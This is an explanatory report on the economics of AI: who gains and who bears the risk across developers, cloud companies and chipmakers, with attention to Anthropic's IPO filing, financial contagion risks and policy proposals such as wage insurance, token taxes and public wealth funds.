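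Researchers from the institute and its partners looked for the audits of 391 employers and found 18. Employers decide whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the other 373 broke it. Colorado passed a wider law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and insurance, and xAI and the US Justice Department have sued to overturn it.

### The case for automated decisions

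Defenders of these systems point out that human decisions are also biased and costly. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 9% less likely to get a reply than equally qualified applicants with distinctively white names. A system that halved that gap would help Black applicants even though it was still biased.

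Some tested systems do better than people. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of New York bail decisions to simulate an algorithm that predicts which defendants will miss court or commit crimes. They estimated that it could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing crime. In a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel found that people interviewed by an AI voice agent received 12% more job offers than people interviewed by human recruiters. Human recruiters made the final decisions. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

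These results are a strong reason not to ban automated decisions, but they do little to justify using systems that nobody has tested. Software can also repeat one mistake across far more applications than a recruiter can. Workday told the court that its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period covered by the lawsuit, so even a small bias could affect many people.

Developers also say that their safeguards have improved. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger limits and parental controls. In OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91% between two 2025 versions of GPT-5. That is an improvement, though about one answer in eleven still failed. Many of these changes came after families sued, which suggests that the threat of liability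 helped.

The people who bear the risks of AI may also benefit from it. Many nurses want the flexibility that apps offer, and a teenager may learn algebra from the same chatbot that gives another teenager bad advice. Pedestrians never chose to share the road with Waymo's driverless taxis, and most of them are safer for it. Over 56.7 million miles, the taxis were involved in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have been, according to research by the company. But a pupil whose classmates make a fake nude picture of her gets no benefit that could make up for the harm.

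## Who receives the profits and who carries the financial risk

A customer's payment for an AI product can pass through an application company, a model developer, a cloud company and a chipmaker. So far the cloud companies and chipmakers have earned large profits, while several developers and application companies have struggled to cover their costs.

### From the customer's payment to the chipmaker

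Suppose a law firm pays $100 a month for a program that checks contracts. The seller usually has no model of its own and pays a developer such as Anthropic for every token the program sends or receives. The developer pays cloud companies, and part of that money goes to chipmakers such as Nvidia.

The table shows results for one company at each stage. The cloud and chip figures are a year older than Anthropic's. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of providing the service.

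| Stage | Company and period | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Replit (coding tools), 2025 | not comparable | gross margin swung between −14% and 36% |
| Developer | Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.1 billion | operating loss of $1.3 billion |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, July–September 2025 | $33.0 billion | operating profit of $11.4 billion (35%) |
| Chips | Nvidia, August–October 2025 | $57.0 billion | operating profit of $36.0 billion (63%) |

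Anthropic spent about $58 of every $100 of revenue on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, up from about $48 in the second quarter. Staff and other costs took another $45, which left an operating loss of about $3. Anthropic attributed the increase in computing's share mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, so its suppliers received much of the money it might otherwise have kept.

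If the law firm's software company passes half of the $100 to a developer with Anthropic's costs, the developer spends $29 on computing. A cloud company with Amazon's margin keeps $10 of that and spends $19. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts equipment at about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI data centre, so about $13 of the $19 goes on chips and other hardware, of which a supplier with Nvidia's margin keeps $8. The cloud company and the chipmaker together earn $18, and the developer loses almost $2. The $10 is probably an overestimate, because renting out AI chips may be less profitable than Amazon's older services.

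This example understates the chipmaker's advantage, because customers' payments don't yet cover the chips cloud companies are buying. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $400 billion in 2025. Their investment would then exceed their combined cash flow from operations for the first time. Nvidia's profits therefore come largely from money these companies borrowed or earned from advertising, shopping and office software.

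### What developers' losses say about extraction

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the shares promised to the noteholders became worth more, and the company had to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. The noteholders, including Amazon, gained at the expense of the other shareholders.

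Anthropic's operating loss was much smaller, at $693 million. Excluding share-based pay and non-cash donations, it made an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore calls the company profitable. That fairly describes its cash flow, but share-based pay is still a cost, which existing shareholders bear when their stakes shrink.

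Other recent results were much worse. Anthropic's operating loss exceeded $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

As long as investors pay part of the cost of serving users, it is hard to say that developers are extracting wealth from those users. Jacobin's *The Era of Cheap AI Is Over* puts the cost of running ChatGPT in early 2026 at about $17 billion a year, or roughly $20 per weekly user. Only some 35 million of its 800–900 million weekly users paid for it. The article argues that developers kept prices artificially low to make people dependent and planned to raise them later. Uber followed a similar path, so the fear is reasonable. But Egan and colleagues' card data show that most paying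 customers leave their provider within a year, which suggests that few are captive yet.

Owners can grow rich while a company loses money, because its share price depends on the profits that buyers expect. When Anthropic went public, existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock, and the buyers will bear the loss if the expected profits never arrive. So far, part of the wealth that early investors and employees have gained has come from later investors rather than from users or workers.

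### Who owns the companies

Anthropic's stock market listing shows how much the companies in the chain own of one another. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, in an IPO that closed on 20 November. Excluding the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, it raised $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

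Seven technology companies (Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm) bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Five of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing, directly or through partners. Broadcom sells it equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. Google and Amazon hold 13.4% and 14.6% of the company. They also rent computing power to it, compete with it, and run two of the three cloud marketplaces that handle nearly half of its sales.

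A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic can profit from both its sales to the company and its shares, and can lose on both if Anthropic fails. Such investments also make demand look stronger than it is, because some of the money a developer spends on chips came from the chipmaker.

According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors. Other people own shares through funds. Large investors in Anthropic's previous funding round, in May, included GIC, which invests the Singapore government's reserves, and the fund managers Capital Group and Fidelity.

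Most American shares belong to people with high incomes. Lichtenberg reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that the top fifth of earners hold 87% of shares and mutual funds.

| | Bottom 40% of earners | Top 20% of earners |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth in shares | $1.7 trillion | $49.8 trillion |
| Income from work, per year | $1.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| Shares as a multiple of yearly pay | 0.9 | 6.0 |

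Morgan Stanley calculates that a top-earning household needs its shares to rise by 4% to offset a 1% loss of pay. The bank is presumably comparing effects on spending, because a 4% rise in this group's shares is worth about $2 trillion, while 1% of its pay is only $83 billion. At the same ratio of share gains to lost pay, households in the bottom 40% would need their shares to rise by about 25% to offset a 1% loss of pay. Share ownership therefore gives some protection to many office workers whose jobs AI threatens, but almost none to a call-centre agent with few savings.

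### Who controls Anthropic, and what its founders have pledged

Most owners of Anthropic's shares have a claim on its profits but little power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the US stock-market regulator on 26 October, describes two special shares that pay their holders nothing. The seven co-founders jointly hold one, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may have no financial interest in the company, holds the other and elects a majority of the board.

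The founders' share controls three of the seven board seats, and the trust controls the other four. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, but according to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google own shares with no general vote, although their supply and financing contracts give them other rights.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the offer price, each stake is worth about $20 billion, so each founder would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. The seven pledges total about $112 billion. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund,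 worth $70 billion at the same price.

If the founders keep their word, a large part of their gain will go to other people. But the recipients may not be the translators or clerks whom AI has displaced, and the sums will shrink if the share price falls. The founders can also give the money away without giving up power, because their special share keeps its votes until the company that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

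Founder control is common among technology companies, and investors accept it. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share. Founder control could protect the public if it lets Anthropic turn down a profitable but dangerous product, but it could also harm the public because outside shareholders could not replace leaders who made bad decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of shareholders, but does not give those people a vote.

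### When a country imports its AI

In most countries, the profits from AI go largely to foreign companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. One of its two industries, such as customer service, can use AI, while the other, such as care work, cannot. A firm that adopts AI stops employing less skilled workers. These workers all move to the other industry, where each extra worker adds less, so their pay falls.

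The supplier charges firms a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access, and both fees leave the country. The usage fee raises the cost of every unit that firms produce, while the access fee reduces the number of firms that can afford to enter the market, so customers have less choice.

In many older models, firms replace fewer workers when machines are more expensive. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a small rise in AI fees brings no jobs back, because each firm uses either AI or less skilled workers. Displaced workers can lose their jobs when AI arrives and then face higher prices when the supplier raises its fees, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

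The model breaks the change in a country's real income into three parts:

income with AI ÷ income without AI = (c₀ ÷ c₁)ᵃ × [F ÷ (F + f)]ᵇ × (Y₁ ÷ Y₀)

The first part compares the cost of producing a unit before and after AI, c₀ and c₁. The second part measures the loss of choice when firms pay an access fee f on top of a domestic licence fee F. The third part compares incomes, measured against prices in the industry without AI. The exponent a is the share of spending that goes to the industry with AI, and b is smaller when customers switch easily between firms. The same formula works for displaced workers if Y stands for their own pay. The numbers in the table are made up, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.25.

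| | Cheap AI | Expensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit in the industry with AI | −30% | −5% |
| Access fee, as a share of the licence fee | 0% | 25% |
| National income, before the first two effects | +2% | −5% |
| Displaced workers' pay, before the first two effects | −20% | −18% |
| National income, after all effects | +22% | −8% |
| Displaced workers' pay, after all effects | −4% | −20% |

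When a country buys AI from a foreign supplier, low fees make the country much richer and displaced workers slightly poorer, while high fees make both poorer. Firms adopt AI even when fees are high, because each one counts its own savings and ignores the fees leaving the country and the fall in wages. If the supplier raises fees too far, firms will go back to hiring people. The most it can charge falls as more firms adopt AI, because displaced workers become cheaper to hire.

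The result depends on strong assumptions. If the industry without AI needs skilled and less skilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, higher fees can leave displaced workers a little better off. The model also assumes a single supplier, whereas businesses today can choose between several developers. The loss from displacement could therefore occur now, while the loss from high prices is a risk if a monopoly develops. Leigh likewise fears that a few developers could become "toll roads" that every bank, law firm and shop has to use.

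### Countries that export office work

Countries such as India and the Philippines could lose in another way, because they sell the kind of service that AI can now perform. India's technology and outsourcing industry employs more than 5 million people, and the Philippine industry had about 1.8 million workers in 2024.

Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $100,000 a year and replaces it with an AI system that costs $30,000. The bank and its customers gain $70,000, an American developer receives $30,000, and the Philippines loses $100,000 of exports. The United States could tax the winners to help its own displaced workers, but it has no system for compensating workers in Manila.

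Exporters could use AI, cut their prices and win more customers. Athey and Scott Morton doubt that this will offset the losses, because worldwide adoption would push prices down everywhere. The size of the loss is still a forecast, and the Philippine industry was adding jobs as recently as 2024. These countries also buy AI and gain from its low price, though that does little for workers who lose their jobs.

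Countries that make AI equipment are already gaining. Most of the chips and servers in American data centres come from abroad, chiefly from Asia. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that prices have climbed for inputs such as memory chips, which raises their makers' income.

### Whether AI has already raised profits or lowered the labour share

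AI has clearly raised the profits of companies that supply it. Morgan Stanley expects AI-related companies to provide nearly 40% of earnings growth in the S&P 500 this year and next. Critics make the broader claim that companies using AI are already replacing labour and keeping the savings.

American profit figures for the second quarter of 2026 seem to support that claim. Non-financial companies' profits rose by $400.9 billion at an annual rate and reached 15.2% of the value these companies added, close to the highest share since the Second World War. Lichtenberg reports that Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley traced the rise to prices. Companies charged 2.30 cents more per unit of output, while their labour and other costs per unit barely changed.

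A price rise like that lowers the labour share without any automation. If a company sells a unit for $1.00 and spends 60 cents on labour, labour's share is 60%. If the price rises to $1.023 and nothing else changes, the share falls to 58.7%. Large savings from AI should have lowered the cost of labour per unit, unless wages rose as fast. Lichtenberg writes that companies used AI as cover for raising prices, but Gapen's figures show only that prices rose. Gapen also thought the pattern would be hard to sustain.

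The official US measure of the labour share in private non-farm business fell from more than 60% around 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused that part, though earlier automation may have contributed, as Moll and colleagues argue. Carollo and colleagues, who work at the US Federal Reserve, find that AI's effects on productivity and the labour market are still small, and that the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes. For now, an economy-wide shift of income from workers to owners because of AI is a forecast.

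### What the boom has added to US output

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare actual investment with what it would have been on its 2015–22 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above that trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output.

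The rise in share prices that came with the boom has added a similar amount, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Shareholders gain first from higher share prices, and some of the money they spend then goes to shops, restaurants and their staff.

The boom has also hurt other parts of the economy. The extra demand pushes up interest rates, which makes buying or building a house more expensive. Over the past year, construction spending on non-residential buildings other than data centres and power projects fell by 13% after adjusting for costs. Tariffs and empty offices probably contributed to the fall, and Furman does not attribute all of it to AI.

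Furman's figures measure how much the spending has added to demand, not AI's overall benefit. They leave out any gain in productivity, which Furman thinks has begun but is "debatable and not large", and most of the value that people get from free chatbots, which GDP hardly counts.

### How losses could reach the public

Developers have promised to pay for computing power years before they know whether customers will want it. Anthropic has signed contracts worth $630 billion, and it has to pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity (Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Using the final prospectus, Zinner counts roughly $900 billion in total commitments, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the flotation, which added about $117 billion. The combined $248 billion covers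 that year's payments more than three times over, but little more than a quarter of the total.

If sales disappoint, the loss will fall first on Anthropic's shareholders, then on the suppliers it cannot pay, and then on whoever lent to those suppliers. Much of this debt does not appear in the big technology companies' accounts. Typically, investors set up a new company that borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to a technology company. In October 2025 funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the company that owns Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. That company raised about $27 billion, mostly from bond investors. Meta rents the site on short leases that it can renew.

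Suppose investors put $2 billion into such a company, lenders put in $8 billion, and the tenant leaves after a few years. If the site and its ageing chips then sell for $5 billion, the investors lose all their money and the lenders lose $3 billion. The tenant loses little, unless it has guaranteed part of the value. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these structures can hide such guarantees and leave lenders dependent on a few tenants.

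The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble at one company could spread quickly. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank also thought share prices still looked stretched by some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

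Pension savers would bear some of the losses. Pension funds and insurers buy bonds like Hyperion's, and index funds hold companies in proportion to their market value, so AI companies make up more of people's savings after their share prices rise. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the American stock market's rise in value since ChatGPT's release. Savers bear the whole loss in an individual retirement account, while taxpayers may have to make up a shortfall in a traditional public pension.

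Taxpayers would also pay if a government rescued a failing company. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) criticizes public guarantees because, like pension savings, they can pass losses to households while a few owners keep the gains. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make chips cheaper to finance, then withdrew the remark the same day. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout. A government can keep that promise most easily when only one developer fails. But governments rescued banks in 2008 because they feared for deposits and lending across the economy, and they would have a similar reason to act if AI debts threatened banks or insurers.

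Even without a rescue, a crash would hurt people who never owned a share. In Furman's simulation, the end of the boom cuts growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is far from a recession. It also raises unemployment by about 0.3 points, or roughly half a million people. But the simulation uses the Federal Reserve's model, which treats a bust as roughly the mirror image of a boom, so it is of little use for estimating the effects of a panic in which lenders stop lending to everyone, the danger that worries the Bank of England.

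Big Tech's spending on AI may still pay off, but Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns of the largest misallocation of capital in history unless productivity rises very sharply. After the telecoms crash of 2001, investors lost fortunes but the public kept the cables. A similar crash in AI would leave less behind, because data centres' buildings and power lines last for decades but their chips wear out or become obsolete within years.

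### The case that competition will pass the gains to buyers

Optimists reply that no developer can charge high prices for long. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, rejects the view that the boom serves only oligarchs and compares AI with the internet, which the economist Paul Krugman dismissed in 1998. Studies have since found that consumers gained greatly from online shopping and households from fast connections.

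Price competition between developers is already strong. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon did about as well on coding tasks as Anthropic's best public model, at about half the cost per task, according to the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 11% in the third.

Open-weight models also limit what developers of closed models can charge. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computers can run the models and sell access. Suppose a task costs $1.00 in computing and several companies offer it on an open-weight model for $1.10. If a closed model's better answer is worth 50 cents more to the customer, its developer can charge at most $1.60. As the open model improves, that limit falls towards $1.10. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the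 best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December.

A developer with a three-month lead has little time to charge a high price for any one model. But a developer that always stays three months ahead can keep charging extra, especially for work where small improvements are valuable. Its customers may also find it hard to leave once they have built their software around its products. Sacra reports that about 11,900 large customers provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and these customers would probably find it harder to switch than somebody with a $20 subscription. Companies that publish open models could also stop doing so. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, the flagship model it launched in November.

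Competition between AI developers does little to reduce the profits of chipmakers and cloud companies. Open-weight models also need chips and data centres, and if low prices lead people to use more AI, the owners of scarce chips can charge more. Buyers will receive most of the gain only if chipmakers and cloud companies also face strong rivals. Google and Amazon have begun to compete with Nvidia by making their own processors, but they also rent out data centres and together own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

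## Ways to share the gains and pay for the losses

Competition can pass AI's gains on to buyers, but it doesn't compensate people who lost work. Liability suits, power tariffs for large users and the Anthropic founders' pledges return some money, though rarely to displaced workers. Legislators, economists and developers have proposed larger schemes, ranging from about $700 million a year for workers displaced by AI to a $7 trillion public fund.

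### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, paid people aged 50 and over half of the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Under those terms, a translator whose salary fell from $50,000 to $38,000 would lose $24,000 over two years and get $10,000 back. The payments start only when she takes a new job, so she has a reason to take one sooner.

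The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below TAA's age limit. Eligible workers returned to work faster and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme paid for itself. A randomised Canadian trial in the 1990s was less encouraging. It offered displaced workers three-quarters of the gap between their old and new pay if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. Employment rose slightly, but the gain soon faded.

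Retraining has a mixed record. In 28 American areas, Mathematica randomly assigned jobseekers to different levels of help. Personal help from career advisers raised earnings over the next 30 months, but adding money for training did not raise them further. Hyman found that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which combined training with longer benefits, raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for a local industry did better. In the randomised trials that Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed, these programmes raised earnings by roughly an eighth to a third. However, they choose people they expect to succeed, and some of the most successful programmes trained people for IT support, which is now highly exposed to AI.

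Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes two newer proposals. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass propose paying employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee post. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggest a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for automation, starting at about $700 million a year, which would help 70,000 people at $10,000 each.

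The second design depends on showing that AI caused a job loss, which is hard even for the economists who study it. Employers could blame AI for ordinary layoffs to get their staff more help, or deny its role to avoid bad publicity. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on why the employer cut the job. But neither wage insurance nor most unemployment benefits reach graduates who were never hired, the group with the clearest losses so far. Subsidised trainee posts would suit them better.

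### What a tax on AI use would raise

A token tax applies to each token a model processes or to the money a developer earns by selling tokens. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever is higher, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The money would create jobs in fields such as housing, child care and elder care. These jobs would offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

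Anthropic sold about $16.8 billion of AI services in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion at a yearly rate. A 5% tax on these sales would raise $3.4 billion a year, about $12 for each of 270 million American adults. If all developers together sold three times as much, the tax would raise $10 billion, or $37 per adult. These estimates are too high, because some of the sales are to foreign customers and the tax would raise prices, which would reduce demand.

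That is a small sum if it is shared among everybody, but a lot of money for a targeted programme. A tax of about 1% on Anthropic's sales alone would cover Mittal and Manning's $700 million.

Casar's tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the jobs programme would grow when people need it. But unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, so the tax would go up while customers were already cutting their spending.

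Open-weight models are harder to tax, because a firm can run one on its own computers without buying tokens. Casar's bill would tax a firm that used such a model to cut its workforce costs, but a tax inspector would find it difficult to prove that the firm had done so. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose collecting the tax where AI is used rather than where the computers are, so that a developer could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre abroad. Auditors would first check token counts from outside, then apply standard tax rates, and finally inspect a company's systems.

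### Taxes on computing and capital

Governments could instead tax the chips and data centres. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the two approaches in a model where production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI can do. In the model, whichever is scarcer earns the larger share of income.

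Suppose cognitive work and hardware each earn half of national income and neither can easily replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If AI makes cognitive work ten times more plentiful relative to hardware, hardware's share rises to 91% and cognitive work's share falls to 9%. Even if AI did all the cognitive work, a 10% tax on that work would then raise only 0.9% of national income, down from 5%, while the same tax on hardware income would raise 9.1%. Growiec and colleagues therefore rate the token tax as the least effective option in the long run, although at first it may reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because few people own AI companies.

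The paper's criticism applies less to the bills in Congress than it seems to. In the model, the AI tax falls only on software, but a customer who buys tokens also pays for the hardware behind them. Anthropic spends most of its revenue on computing, so a tax on its sales would also tax the use of chips. The result also requires software to keep growing faster than hardware. If the two grow at the same rate, as the paper assumes for the long run, AI's share stops falling.

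Capital taxes are harder to enforce across borders, because companies can build data centres or book profits elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues think many such taxes would need international agreement. Land taxes avoid this problem, but natural resources account for less than 5% of income. Another proposal in their survey would cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits and pay the proceeds to citizens.

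Senator Ron Wyden has drafted an excise tax on data-centre operators, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). He would also remove tax breaks such as bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment at once. On $1 billion of chips, a company paying 21% tax saves $210 million immediately instead of $42 million a year for five years. At 8% interest, getting the saving early is worth about $29 million. The excise tax would also fall on data centres that run online shops and film streaming, and cloud companies could pass some of it on to their customers.

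### Public ownership of AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would collect a tax in shares. Each AI company with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales would issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, and an investor who owned 10% would then own 5%. Existing shareholders, including pension savers, would bear the cost. The bill also covers makers of AI chips and operators of AI data centres, and it would require large companies with other businesses to split off their AI operations.

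Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund that his office estimates would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5% a year would give every American about $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors. Under the bill's text (*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*), those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit.

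The payout is the weakest part of the design. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, but young AI companies seldom pay dividends and Nvidia pays very small ones, so it is unclear where $350 billion a year would come from. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, propose regular sales, which they say would not dilute the fund's influence. But selling 5% of its holding every year would cut the government's stake from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

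Sanders' office also says that companies would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would get less. Alaska's oil fund paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a smaller version in which AI companies give 5% of their equity to the public, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). If it covered the same companies at the same prices, the fund would be worth $700 billion and could pay each person about $100 a year. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that a voluntary stake would probably carry no voting rights, and that this government or the next could give up the stake without consulting the public.

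Growiec and colleagues prefer broad ownership of capital ("universal basic capital") to most other policies. Payments from a fund grow with the companies it invests in, whereas legislators have to keep raising a fixed benefit. However, ownership would soon become concentrated again if people could sell or accumulate their stakes.

### What cash payments achieve

The largest recent American trial of cash payments, by the non-profit OpenResearch, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Altman and OpenAI helped fund it. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than a comparison group of 2,000 people who got $50 a month, and their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. A smaller German trial gave just over 100 people €1,200 a month for three years and found no reduction in work. In Kenya, payments of about $0.75 a day from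 the charity GiveDirectly did not reduce total work, but many people moved from paid labour to running small businesses.

These trials are good evidence that most people keep working when they receive modest payments, but weaker evidence about a national scheme. Donors funded the payments, so nobody's taxes rose, and recipients knew that the payments would end. None of the trials took place in an economy where AI had removed most of the jobs.

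The main obstacle is cost. The table compares the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month with what AI taxes and funds might provide each year.

| | Total per year | Per US adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5% tax on $200 billion of AI sales | $10 billion | $37 |
| 5% payout from a 5% public stake | $35 billion | $130 |
| 5% payout from a 50% public stake | $350 billion | $1,300 |
| Cost of $1,000 a month for every adult | $3,240 billion | $12,000 |

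All the revenue from AI sales would cover only about 6% of the cost of a universal income. It could become affordable if AI made the whole economy much larger, but today a government would have to pay for it mainly with other taxes. Paying $1,000 a month to 500,000 displaced workers would cost $6 billion a year, which the 5% sales tax could cover.

### Paying creators as a group

A levy could pay authors without anyone measuring what each book contributed to a model. Developers would pay a share of their revenue into a fund, and a collecting society would distribute it. Germany has long had a similar levy on copying machines, whose makers pay a fee that reaches authors and publishers. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence under which developers could train on any lawfully obtained work and would pay royalties set by a government body. Sweden's music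 rights society, STIM, launched a voluntary collective licence for AI the same year.

A 2% levy on Anthropic's current sales would raise $1.3 billion a year, or about $1,300 each for a million creators. How the money is divided matters as much as the rate. Paying creators by past sales would favour famous authors, while paying them equally would attract people who publish AI-written books to claim a share. Publishers and record labels might also take much of the money, as publishers did in the Anthropic settlement. Writers who object to AI cannot refuse to take part in a compulsory licence.

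### Bargaining over workplace AI

Bargaining rights let workers influence how an employer introduces AI, whereas taxes and payments compensate them afterwards. German works councils, which employees elect, can block software that monitors staff until the employer reaches an agreement with them or an arbitration board decides. Since 2021 they have also been able to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense.

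In the United States, workers mostly get protections against automation through unions. Las Vegas hospitality workers won contracts in 2023 that require advance notice of new technology and pay workers who lose their jobs to it $2,000 for each year of service. Like a tax on automated jobs, these payments give hotels a reason to consider part of a worker's loss before automating a job.

Employers warn that such rights discourage investment. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested a related idea by comparing German companies that had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards with similar companies that did not. They found that worker directors neither reduced investment nor raised wages. Unions also cover only about 6% of American private-sector workers, and freelancers and people looking for a first job have no employer to bargain with.

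### What developers have proposed

OpenAI published a list of policy proposals in April 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), it includes taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour week and a public wealth fund that AI companies would partly finance. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 each. In August OpenAI awarded grants to 14 projects, which would total at most $1.4 million in cash under that limit.

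Anthropic's list of October 2025 included token taxes, wealth funds and a national value-added tax, but it said that the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions. Sanders' bill nevertheless cites it as proof that Anthropic has proposed a wealth fund. The company went further in June 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different measures for different levels of unemployment:

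| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, training grants, incentives to keep staff, and letting existing investment accounts hold AI shares |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, aid for particular industries, and incentives to slow job cuts |
| Unprecedented | New taxes, and possibly basic income, public funds or shared equity |

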